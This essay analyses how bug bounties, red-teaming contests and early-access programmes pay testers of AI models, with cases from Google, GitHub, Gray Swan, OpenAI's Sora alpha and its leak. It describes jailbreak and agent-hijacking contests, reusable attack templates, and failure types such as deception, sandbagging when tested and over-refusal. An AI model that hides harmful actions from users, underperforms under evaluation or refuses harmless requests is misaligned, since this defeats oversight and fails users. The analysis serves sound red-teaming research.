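On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting most reports to its open-source bug bounty programme, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw since 2022. Google attributed the decision to "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports of software supply chain weaknesses, which would let an attacker tamper with code before it reaches users. It expects to give an update on a new format in the first quarter of 2027.

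This was one of the two comparison programmes in the study by Wang and colleagues, and Google had not raised its rewards when it raised the others in 2024. Larger rewards are therefore unlikely to have caused the surge in reports, because the reward per report had stayed much the same while writing a report had become much easier.

Google had already tried something milder. In March 2026, it warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist and others describing real issues with little impact (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions that month. If so, this worked no better for Google than it had for curl, presumably because a company can't reliably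 tell who used AI.

GitHub took a different approach and kept its bounty open. From 27 July 2026 it split the programme in two, with lower rewards for the public and higher ones for invited "VIP" researchers, as GitHub (2026) explained that month:

| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

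GitHub's public rewards are at most half of what it paid before, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. GitHub also began limiting people without a good record on HackerOne to four submissions while they establish one.

The limit probably deters worthless reports more than the lower public rewards do. Someone who expects $5 from each report needs to send hundreds, and four would earn only $20. The limit's effect depends on how hard it is to open a new account, and curl's bans were weak because people could open new ones. Lower public rewards also make worthless reports less profitable, but they reduce the reward for good reports from people who haven't yet qualified for the VIP programme.

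GitHub describes the aim as "you don't earn more by submitting more. You earn more by submitting better." The rules only partly match this. A researcher can qualify for the VIP programme with either one critical finding or seven low-severity ones. Someone good at finding easy flaws could report seven for $1,750 and then, as a VIP, earn $1,000 for each one after that. A critical finding pays 40 times as much as a low-severity one in the public programme but only 30 times as much in the VIP programme, so the higher VIP rewards don't give members a stronger incentive to favour severe findings. In the invented example with AI testers, a severe finding had to pay 360 times as much as an easy one just to cover the time it took, though GitHub's critical flaws may not be that hard to find.

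### Worthless reports and minor ones

Much of the discussion of AI-generated reports conflates two problems that need different solutions. One is worthless reports, which describe flaws that don't exist and waste the developer's time. Limits on new accounts help reduce these, as does requiring a working demonstration, which a tool can't easily produce for an imaginary flaw.

A minor report describes a real flaw that hardly matters. Requiring proof won't screen out such reports, because the sender can prove the flaw exists. The developer may then have to pay for the report and spend time on a fix. The obvious remedy is to pay less for minor findings. In May 2026, GitHub decided to reward some valid but low-risk findings with merchandise instead of cash. Curl's experience suggests that minor reports will keep coming even if the developer pays nothing for them, though this does save money. Refusing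 to look at them would be risky, because the sender may have underestimated a serious flaw.

A project can also receive more valid reports than it can handle. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused its payments in the spring of 2026. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between findings and open-source projects' capacity to fix them. Paying for more findings makes little sense when a project already has a backlog of known flaws to fix.

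One solution is to make the finder do the triage. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. At most about one in 20 raw findings became a report. Two large companies that had chosen to run the search did the sorting, rather than the volunteers and small teams who maintain free software.

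SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google has also changed its programme for Android and its own devices to prioritise the kinds of flaw that AI tools have more trouble finding. The top reward is $1.5 million, for an attack on a Pixel phone's security chip that needs no action from the victim and keeps working afterwards. Google cut rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser. The new priorities are sensible for now, but Google will have to keep revising them as the tools improve.

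### From software bugs to model failures

Large numbers of minor reports are more likely for AI models than for software. An AI tool can easily report a software flaw that doesn't exist, but when it attacks a model it gets an actual response, which the developer can check by running the same prompt again. Automated tools could therefore produce thousands of real examples of a model saying something it shouldn't, with very few worth fixing. Most of the triage would then go into deciding whether each failure matters, which is much harder to automate than checking whether it happened.

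Google's engineers can usually trace several reports to a single fault in the code, fix it and mark the rest as duplicates. A model has no single faulty line to find, so two prompts that get the same forbidden answer may exploit one weakness or two, and the developer may not know which until it tries to fix one. This makes a rule that pays only the first finder harder to apply fairly, and it gives testers an incentive to submit small variations, hoping some will count as new.

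Severity is also harder to judge in AI models than in ordinary software. For a software flaw, reviewers can ask what an attacker could read, change or control. How dangerous a model's answer about chemistry is depends on whether it is correct, what else the person would need to know, and how easily they could have found it elsewhere. Anthropic's reviewers agreed only moderately on whether an attack by its crowdworkers had succeeded at all.

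Even a small number of mistakes in judging severity can undo the effect of a large reward. In the worked example, a week spent looking for severe failures at $25,000 each was worth $1,250, and a week spent looking for novel failures at $2,000 each was worth $2,400. A tester could instead find 18 easy failures, which were supposed to earn nothing. If the tester presents all 18 as severe and reviewers wrongly accept 1% of such reports, the week is worth $4,500, more than any honest search under that scheme and more than hourly pay. An error rate of just over 0.5% is enough to make exaggeration the best-paid choice. A higher top reward makes the problem worse, unless the developer spends more on review or penalises exaggeration.

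The Google study suggests that skilled people will move towards a target that pays much more than the others, as long as they can tell in advance which target that is. An AI developer could use this by raising the reward for breaking one particular safeguard, or for making an agent take a specific harmful action such as sending a customer's files to a stranger, because it can define success in those cases beforehand, much as Google can list its most important products. There is much less evidence that a large reward for "severe" failures in general would work, since Google's higher rewards had only a weak effect on the severity of what hunters reported, even though its reviewers had years of practice in judging severity.

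## How do contest rules steer testers between easy and novel failures?

A bounty programme can stay open for years, and the developer pays for each finding it accepts. A contest has a fixed prize pool, a deadline, and a scoring rule for ranking entrants, so the organiser knows in advance what it will spend and when the results will arrive. Entrants earn nothing for failures they find after the deadline.

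Most contests also name their targets in advance. The organiser decides once which failures matter, instead of judging the severity of every report, and software can then check most of the entries. The organiser still has to decide how many points a success earns, and whether a second success of the same kind earns any.

### How the scoring rule changes the best strategy

In this invented example, a target is one forbidden behaviour on one model. An entrant has 20 hours left in a contest and knows a public technique that works on 30 targets and takes ten minutes on each. Looking for a new technique takes ten hours and succeeds 30% of the time. A new technique would work on 30 other targets, also taking ten minutes on each.

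The entrant could repeat the old technique for all 20 hours. A second strategy is to use the old technique once on each of the 30 targets, search for a new one for ten hours, and spend the last five hours using the new technique or, if the search failed, repeating the old one. A third is to search twice, for ten hours each time, and do nothing else. The table gives the expected points for each strategy, rounded.

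| Scoring rule | Repeat | Spread, then search | Search twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per success | 120 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 1 point per distinct target | 30 | 39 | 0.6 |
| 50 points per new technique | 0 | 15 | 30 |

Paying for every success makes repeating one technique the best strategy by far. Paying once per target makes searching for a new technique worthwhile, but only after the entrant has used the old one everywhere it works. It also gives entrants no reason to report a second technique that works on the same 30 targets. The developer would want to know about the second technique, because it would still work after the first was fixed.

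A contest could pay for both targets and techniques. With one point per distinct target, searching twice would be the best strategy only if a new technique earned more than 128 points.

Speed bonuses change the order of work. Under the distinct-target rule, the entrant could search for new failures first and use the public technique afterwards without losing points. But if the first person to break each target gets an extra point, the entrant has to use the public technique first, before rivals who also know it collect those points. Late in a contest, the same bonus can favour novelty, because the remaining targets are the ones that resist the public technique.

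Even a tie-break rule can affect what testers submit. In its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, the mobile industry body GSMA ranked tied entrants first by the share of their submissions that succeeded, then by speed. This was the only penalty for failed attempts, but it gave entrants in a close race a reason not to submit anything they doubted would succeed.

### Early contests and short sessions

OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest for ChatGPT offered $20,000 in API credits and drew over 1,500 entries. That is about $13 in credits per entry, so few people can have entered for the expected prize alone.

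The 2023 DEF CON exercise gave its volunteers timed sessions and awarded points for successes. Gillespie and colleagues report that the volunteers ranged from security consultants and doctoral students to children with no programming knowledge. Short sessions let many people take part, and points gave beginners a goal, but the sessions left no time for a ten-hour search. In the invented example, an entrant with one hour would score six points with the public technique and nothing by looking for a new one. An exercise like this is more useful for showing which failures an ordinary person can cause quickly than for finding obscure ones.

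Gray Swan, an AI security company that tests models for the large developers, started running contests in September 2024. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian described the goal of the first as jailbreaking "as many LLMs as possible, as quickly as possible". Gray Swan counted 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled in Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that some models were jailbroken within minutes, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic usually took many hours. Anyone following the stated goal would have started with the weakest models.

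### The 2025 agent contest

Gray Swan's next big contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor and judging partner. Entrants tried to make AI agents do any of 44 forbidden things, such as reveal another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models whose names Gray Swan hid, and new targets appeared each week. The rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided $171,800 among five kinds of prize. (A "break" is a successful attack.)

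| Prize | Total | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | $86,000 | A high rank by number of breaks, in a single week or overall; speed settled ties |
| Share per break | $45,000 | An equal share of a pool for each break |
| First to finish | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to get every new behaviour in a wave out of one model |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 for each of the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that agents refused |
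| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 new entrants to score a break |

Each entrant could score only once per target (a given behaviour on a given model), but reusing an attack on a different target earned a full point. A ban on automated tools made variants slower to produce. Only the prize for over-refusal, the least dangerous kind of failure, required an entrant's submissions to be meaningfully different from one another regardless of target, and it made up about 6% of the money. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, which advertises its contests to developers, says that participants are "incentivized to find what's novel". The 2025 rules created that incentive only indirectly, when an entrant ran out of targets that the old attacks could break.

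Every break also earned one point, however hard the model was to attack. Gray Swan's (2025) results show one break for every 68 attempts on the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one for every 15 on the least robust, Llama 3.3 70B. An entrant with limited time would do best to avoid the Claude model. The $300 bonus encouraged harder attacks, since nobody could win it for a model without breaking the behaviours that were hardest to break in that model, but the amount was the same for every model.

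*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and produced 62,000 breaks. That works out to $2.77 in prizes per break. Anthropic's crowdworkers cost about $4.40 per success, though the two projects defined success differently.

The five leading entrants each finished with exactly 924 breaks. Since 924 is 44 times 21, they had probably broken all 44 behaviours on 21 of the 22 models. (Gray Swan added two models near the end.) If so, they had almost no points left to earn, and only speed could separate them. The strongest testers would then have had no financial reason to look for a second way of breaking anything.

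### Who wins the money

Gray Swan paid 161 people, or about 8% of entrants. As many as 50 of them may have received only the $100 newcomer prize. The top ten entrants won about $53,700, or 31% of the money, for about 14% of the breaks. The typical entrant received nothing, as in Anthropic's public challenge a month earlier. One reason was that Gray Swan carried sums under $100 over to later contests instead of paying them out. In Gray Swan's example, a break was worth $5 from the shared pool, so an entrant with ten breaks and no other prize would have had $50 and would have had to wait for payment.

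The biggest earner, with $9,262, came fourth in the overall ranking. Fourth place paid only $1,250, so most of their winnings came from the weekly, first-to-finish and other prizes. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, which for some may have been worth more than the cash.

If ten people are much better than everyone else, a contest is a cheap way to find them, and they should win most of the money. But the results then depend on a few people's habits. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in Gray Swan's later contest on hijacking agents, and that a small number of skilled competitors also had a disproportionate influence on the results.

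Fewer people may now be able to win. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to test the leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. In October 2026 the company relaunched the platform with a $300,000 contest, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. It also added easier challenges between contests, training certificates, and a way for top performers to be invited to do paid work. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes the $300,000 challenge as a way to find the next generation of red teamers, so the prizes partly pay for recruitment.

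Some of Gray Swan's smaller contests reward testers mostly with recognition. Its *proving ground* gives ten points for each successful break, special recognition for finishing first, and credit for taking part week after week. These rules encourage practice, which suits a training ground, but awarding ten points for any break again gives testers a reason to choose easy ones.

### One attack, many targets

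The 2025 contest paid entrants to use one technique against many targets, and they did. Zou and colleagues converted the successful single-message attacks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then linked nearly identical attacks aimed at different behaviours. Some groups of linked attacks covered at least five behaviours and two models. One template, which needed only a new request inserted each time, worked for 58% of the behaviours on one Google model and 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. Most attacks, however, were tailored to a particular behaviour and model.

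These groups could come from one person reusing a template, several people finding the same template independently, or people copying each other. The rules barred entrants from sharing their attacks until 30 days after the contest, and competition gave them a reason to comply. Reuse is the simplest explanation for many of the groups, because the scoring rule rewarded it.

The hijacking contest produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, and some strategies worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios. Before counting, Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, meaning the same text sent to the same model in the same scenario. An attack with one changed word would count again, so the 8,648 successes probably represent far fewer different ideas. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may make attacks look more transferable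 than they are.

That contest did raise the standard for success in another way. To earn anything, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no sign that anything had gone wrong. The organisers also gave each entrant a different set of false names for the models and varied which model appeared first. As a result, most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, even though the organisers paid nothing extra for attacks on unpopular ones.

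Variants do have some value, because they show the developer how many behaviours and models share a weakness, and so how urgent a repair is. But an experiment with automated attackers suggests that a large collection of them can mislead. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes how researchers ran two attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new kinds of attack. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 of 40 tests, and the other failed 11. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

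The researchers think part of the reason is that the tools kept reusing a trick once it worked. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks compared wording, and one tool passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A contest that removes only exact duplicates has a similar weakness. The researchers responded by sorting attacks by technique and adding a reward for each working attack that used a new one. Zorz reports that agents trained this way resisted standard attacks almost completely, but the researchers also changed the training method, so the reward may not fully explain the improvement.

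### OpenAI's $500,000 for novel failures

The largest attempt to pay people directly for novelty was a contest OpenAI opened in August 2025 on Kaggle, a data science competition website. It offered $500,000 for previously unreported vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI can't withdraw such a model or add safeguards to copies people already have, so failures it doesn't know about are a particular worry.

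*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) lists the types of failure that OpenAI wanted, including deception, misuse of tools, and underperforming on purpose when the model detects a test. The contest had no checklist of targets, and entrants had to write up their findings for a panel of judges. Under these rules, a team gains nothing by submitting the same trick 100 times with different wording, and it can spend weeks on one idea without hurting its chances.

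But entrants had to guess what would count as new because, as Weedon points out, it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about or had dealt with. More than 600 teams entered, according to Holistic AI, a company whose project was one of the ten the judges picked. Prize money therefore averaged at most about $830 per team, and most teams got nothing for what may have been several people's work.

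In its press release, Holistic AI concludes from its project that companies must govern whole systems of agents, not only the models inside them. That may well be right, but Holistic AI also sells a product for doing this. A judged contest rewards people who can present a finding persuasively, and for a company the publicity may be worth more than the prize. The publicity can attract skilled teams that would never compete for $5 a break, but it can also give them a reason to look for failures that suit their business.

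Weedon's main criticism is that a prize for novelty neglects known harms, such as misinformation and models that work worse in some languages than in others. "What do we already know, and that we're choosing not to address?" Weedon asks. Such a prize would pay nothing for the fabrications a GPT-4 tester noticed in Farsi if OpenAI already knew about them, even if it hadn't fixed them.

The criticism is right about what the prize pays for, but it is weaker as an argument against having one, because a developer that already knows about a failure needs people to fix it more than it needs another report. The exception is when the developer thinks it has fixed the failure and needs someone to check. Neither a novelty prize nor a bounty for new failures pays for that check. Weedon also asks OpenAI to publish which findings led to changes, which would at least show whether OpenAI was fixing the failures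 it paid for.

Judged prizes can be small. Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes for the most interesting attacks in *def con 33*, its contest for the 2025 DEF CON convention, and said that speed would not count. Judges can read a few hundred entries to a small contest but not 62,000 breaks, so the big contests rely on points.

### Paying more when the machine is confident

*Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper, tested a pay rule that rewards surprising errors without asking a judge how surprising they are. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked Mechanical Turk workers to find web pages that a classifier would misjudge. One classifier looked for hate speech and another for adult content, so that advertisers could avoid such pages. The more serious mistake was to pass a hateful page as harmless. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so if a classifier catches 95% of it, someone checking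 random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one such mistake.

The first version paid one cent for every five pages submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. It worked poorly, partly because workers waited up to several hours for a person to confirm each error. Attenberg and colleagues then showed workers the classifier's label immediately. Workers responded by finding the easy errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier labeled hateful. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the job into two tasks, one for each kind of error, which let them reject many of these submissions automatically.

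The final version also scaled the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong with almost complete confidence, and proportionally less if its confidence was, say, 75%. Workers also earned a small bonus for pages that it got right with low confidence.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the results with the usual method, in which people check a sample of pages spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores:

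| | Errors among pages that workers submitted | Errors among pages in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | Over 25% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |

The kinds of error differed even more. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas it had been unsure in most of the errors from the sample. The workers' errors also shared patterns. A new model could learn to sort them, which suggests that workers had found whole areas that the classifier missed. What the new model learned was of little use on the errors from the sample.

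This is good evidence that ordinary people will find surprising failures for small sums, but weaker evidence that the sliding bonus helps. That is because the workers could search the whole web while the checkers could not, and the paper gives no error rates for the earlier versions with a flat bonus. Giving people better directions may also work. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a later method that shows workers a rule the model seems to follow and challenges them to contradict it.

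The rule doesn't transfer directly to red teaming, because there is no score for how confident a developer was that its chatbot wouldn't give a forbidden answer. A contest organiser could instead use the success rate of earlier attacks, and pay more for breaking a target that has resisted most of them. On the 2025 figures, breaking the most robust model would earn about 4.4 times as much as breaking the least robust.

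Paying more for attacks on robust models would probably produce more useful findings. Zou and colleagues found that attacks that beat robust models tended to work on weaker ones. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports the same for the hijacking contest, and adds that attacks developed on weak models didn't transfer as well to strong ones. Entrants might hold back successful attacks to keep a target's price high, so the organiser would have to fix prices before each round, based on the previous round's results.

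## What happens when testers are paid only in early access?

Some developers let outside testers use a model before its release but don't pay them. This can be a good deal for a tester who wants the model anyway. An artist who tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, wrote in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024) that early access gave him "a clear edge over other professionals". He wasn't famous, and he valued the chance to exhibit alongside other artists and travel at OpenAI's expense.

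Other unpaid testers want influence over a product they expect to use, or want to help the public, as some DEF CON volunteers probably did. Some people who jailbreak models outside any programme publish what they find to build a reputation, which a developer that insists on secrecy can't help them do.

After Sora's release, the ChatGPT plan for professionals that included it cost $200 a month. At that price, nine months of free early access was worth about $1,800, which most of the GPT-4 testers would have earned in 18 hours. The access could be worth much more or less to a particular artist, depending on whether it led to paid work.

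In return, the developer gets reports of problems, a record of what people do with the product, and sometimes publicity. It pays for the computing, which is expensive for video, but not for the testers' time.

Early access resembles a stipend, since its value to testers doesn't depend on what they find. Under either arrangement, testers may stop searching to take time off, but those with early access may also stop to use the tool for their own work, which is usually why they signed up.

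Early access also loses value as the release approaches, because much of its value to a professional comes from having something rivals lack. A developer that pays cash can withhold the last payment until the work is done, but one that offers only early access has less and less to withhold.

### Failures that testers meet in their own use

People who use a tool for their own projects mostly report whatever gets in their way. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), more than 300 early users in over 60 countries sent the model more than 500,000 requests in nine months, or about six a day each. The card's main example of what OpenAI learned from them is that artists found the visible watermark on every video limiting. OpenAI then let paying customers download videos without it, but kept hidden data in the file that records where the video came from. OpenAI also concluded that a storytelling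 tool needs more flexibility on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT does.

Both lessons made the product less restrictive, as one would expect from testers whose reward is a better tool. The programme didn't include viewers, whom a visible watermark helps protect from mistaking an artificial video for a real one.

OpenAI had a separate group look for misuse, which an artist making a short film would have had little reason to do. External red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations from September to December 2024, after earlier work on a version without the finished product's safeguards. They tried to produce sexual, violent and deceptive material, and found ways past some of the safeguards and gaps in the checks on uploaded images. OpenAI used the results to adjust its filters.

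The artists made half a million requests, over 30 times the number of generations the red teamers tested, though OpenAI may not have counted the two in the same way. The artists were trying to make good videos, so their requests may have included very few attempts to make forbidden ones. OpenAI used prompts from the artists, along with attacks from the red teamers and prompts written by GPT-4, to build automatic tests of Sora's filters. Ordinary prompts are useful in such tests because they show whether a filter blocks things it shouldn't.

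Artists notice when safeguards block harmless requests, even without any extra incentive. The Domus artist complained that some of Sora's filters blocked harmless images and prompts. By contrast, Gray Swan had to set aside $10,000 in its 2025 agent contest to get people to look for harmless requests that agents refused. Early access is therefore a cheap way to learn that safeguards are too strict, but it doesn't work well for finding out whether a determined attacker can get around them.

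OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it paid the formal red teamers, but it generally pays its outside testers, so it probably at least offered them a fee. The artists had reason to think they were red teamers too, because they say OpenAI used that term when it invited them.

### The Sora alpha and the leak

OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024 with a page of sample videos, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took requests for more on X. The company then gave artists, designers and filmmakers early access in what it called an alpha programme, and soon began publishing their films and comments. VentureBeat's *OpenAI shows off first examples of third party creators using Sora* noted that all the artists in an early batch praised the tool. It called this a sensible promotional exercise, since OpenAI was unlikely to publish artists who disliked Sora. In July OpenAI published more of the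 artists' videos.

According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), artists only had to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details secret while Sora was in development. They didn't have to give feedback or even use the tool. The Domus artist agrees that he had no duty to report bugs or promote the company, and says he would have refused to take part if he had.

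On 26 November 2024, a group of the artists posted an open letter on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under the account name "PR-Puppets". A page next to the letter let anyone type a prompt and get a Sora clip of up to ten seconds.

The group had let the public use Sora but had not leaked a copy of the model. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the page's code, said the page sent each request to OpenAI's own servers using login details stored on Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore end the leak by refusing the requests. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, points out that a leak of the model's code and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) would have done far more damage.

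OpenAI cut off access after about three hours. In a statement dated 9 December in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, Elwes (2024), one of the protesters, says that visitors made 217 videos before access ended and that long queues had formed. The alpha testers sent about 230 requests in an average three hours, so the leak added roughly three hours' worth of ordinary use.

To stop it, OpenAI shut out all of the roughly 300 artists, most of whom had nothing to do with the protest. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". By the next morning more than 630 people had signed the letter, according to Quartz, but anyone could sign, so the number doesn't show how many testers agreed.

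Sora went on sale two weeks after the leak. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) that only a small set of invited testers could make videos of people. An invitation from OpenAI therefore still had some value after the release.

OpenAI also kept showing artists' films. In *Here's What Happened When We Prompted Sora With Taglines From Oscar-Winning Documentaries*, anlen and Cizek describe exclusive promotional screenings for industry executives in New York, Los Angeles and Tokyo. The company put $3 million into Sora Selects, a showcase of short films by ten artists or teams, according to RightsTech's *Sora Heralds a New Form of Filmmaking* (2025). It is unclear how much of that money reached the filmmakers. Divided among 300 alpha testers, $3 million would have been $10,000 each, enough to pay for 100 hours of work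 at $100 an hour, the rate most GPT-4 testers reported.

### The complaints and OpenAI's reply

The most prominent slogan in *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, a letter by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, was "Artists are not your unpaid R&D". They wrote that hundreds of artists were testing for bugs, giving feedback and doing experimental work without pay for a company worth $150 billion.

OpenAI answered that taking part was voluntary and that artists had "no obligation to provide feedback" or even to use Sora. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator* includes the full statement, in which the company also said that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and helped it decide which features and safeguards to put first. Both sides can be right, because OpenAI got useful work from artists who didn't have to do any. The company's praise for that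 work supports the artists' claim that it was worth something.

The artists also objected to the reward, a competition in which OpenAI would choose a few testers and screen their films. They thought this trivial next to the marketing value the company would receive. The Domus artist puts the prizes in an internal contest at around $1,500. He also thought that was low, but entered because he cared more about the exposure. In its statement, OpenAI pointed to the free access it had given artists and promised to keep supporting them with grants, events and other programmes. The access was also a reward of sorts, and the protesters themselves described it as free and unlimited. But they could hardly have tested Sora without it, so they may have seen it more as equipment than as pay.

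The protesters also complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. The Domus artist remembers being free to publish what he made, as long as he respected intellectual property rights. Both accounts may describe the same check, which he found easy to pass and the protesters found intrusive, or the terms may have changed during the year. OpenAI's statement didn't address approval. The secrecy rule alone might have justified requiring it, since any video from an unreleased model reveals something about what the model can do.

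Last, the artists said that OpenAI was using them for "art washing", by which they meant using artists to persuade the world that Sora was good for art. OpenAI could do this without making anyone promote the product. It had 300 testers to choose from and could publicize the ones who were pleased, while confidentiality made it hard for the others to respond.

### Artists who disagreed with the leak

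Newspapers reported 16 to 20 protesters, so around 95% of the testers did not publicly join the protest. André Allen Anjos, a musician who records as RAC and was also in the alpha, said that most of the artists were "excited about being involved". But Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) reports that a non-disclosure agreement limited what he could say.

The Domus artist gives the fullest case against the leak. He thought the conditions were "more than fair" and disliked the letter's picture of testers as naive pawns. He also noted that the protesters had enjoyed the same benefits for months and left only a few weeks before the release. By then they had little early access left to lose, although they may not have known the release date. Elwes says they also gave up any part in OpenAI's future programmes.

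His main objection was that he couldn't afford to switch to open-source video tools, as the protesters urged artists to do. Anyone can run and modify these tools, but getting good results takes powerful hardware and technical skill. A month or two of Sora, by contrast, would cost $200 to $400. He otherwise agreed with much of the letter and wanted generative AI to be open source.

Tim Boucher, writing from outside the programme, wondered why the artists had signed up. He argued that software companies routinely get free work from their users, and that early access for artists is obviously part of a publicity campaign. He still thought companies should find ways to pay artists for helping to build these systems.

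Most of the artists stayed silent, but that doesn't mean they were satisfied. They were bound by the same secrecy rule as Anjos, and some presumably hoped for a screening or a grant. An artist who wants another invitation has a reason to sound happy, much as an outsourced red teamer has a reason not to annoy the client. The protesters declined to tell Artnet whether they feared repercussions, or whether a public release would settle their complaint about restricted access.

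### Was it the money?

The lack of pay alone can't explain the protest. The artists knew when they joined that OpenAI wasn't paying them, and they stayed for months. Nearly 300 others had the same deal and didn't leak anything.

The protesters' recommendation of open-source tools also suggests that wages were not their main grievance. Artists can use such tools without anyone's approval, but they earn nothing for doing so and may have to buy an expensive computer. The letter does, however, also ask the makers of these tools for "fair compensation to the artists".

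Elwes's later statement focuses on control. In it, Elwes describes the programme as full of legal and creative restrictions, and as a request for advertisements in the form of art. Elwes also asks why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists when artists' work wasn't off limits to OpenAI. A testing fee would not have resolved that dispute, which is about the material companies use to train their models. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* likewise presents the protest as mainly about OpenAI's tight control of the programme and its message, with pay as an additional complaint.

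At the start of the letter, the artists say they received access on the understanding that they would be "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but then found themselves in a publicity campaign. Each of those roles carries some expectation of being listened to, especially that of a red teamer, whose job is to report problems. The artists did influence the product, as the change to the watermark shows, but they seem to have had no say in how OpenAI presented it or them.

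Because most artists were rewarded with exposure rather than money, limits on what they could share also limited what they could earn. A GPT-4 tester paid $100 an hour could keep quiet about the work and still have the money, but an artist turns early access into income by showing people the results. If OpenAI held up a video for a month, it delayed the artist's reward by a month. If it published only flattering work, artists whose work criticises technology got less from the programme than the others did.

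The most plausible explanation for the protest is that OpenAI compensated the artists with exposure, kept control of that exposure, and used the results to advertise. The artists could probably have tolerated any one of these alone. This judgement is based on one protest by about 20 people, whose public statements may have stressed whatever would win the most sympathy.

### Early access for safety researchers

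Other testers have worked for access alone without any such revolt. In January 2025 OpenAI gave researchers at two Spanish universities an early version of its o3-mini language model through a safety testing programme. The researchers used their own software to generate 10,080 harmful requests, 720 for each of 14 kinds of harm (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*). Another model sorted the answers, and the researchers checked the ones it had flagged or couldn't classify by hand. They confirmed 87 unsafe answers, 33 of them about politics and other controversial topics.

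The researchers were apparently paid only in access, yet they searched much more evenly than a bounty would have encouraged them to. A bounty hunter who noticed that politics was producing results would have had good reason to drop the other 13 categories. The researchers wanted to find out how well an automated method covers the whole range, and an unreleased model from a leading developer was a good place to try it. Finding failures was their own project, just as making films was the artists'. Early access gets people to do more of what they already wanted to do, so its value to a developer depends largely on whom the developer invites.

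The Spanish team could also publish, and did so the same month. The paper was mostly good news for OpenAI, because o3-mini gave far fewer unsafe answers than the company's older models. But Arrieta and colleagues cautioned that OpenAI's system had rejected about 45% of the requests as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. The researchers counted these rejections as safe, and advised OpenAI to repeat the tests if the released version didn't have the same block.

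METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what advanced AI models can do, has a longer-running arrangement of this kind. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and says these companies have given it access to models and free tokens, meaning prepaid use. METR takes no funding from AI companies. Donors cover most of its costs, and a contract with the European AI Office covers a small share.

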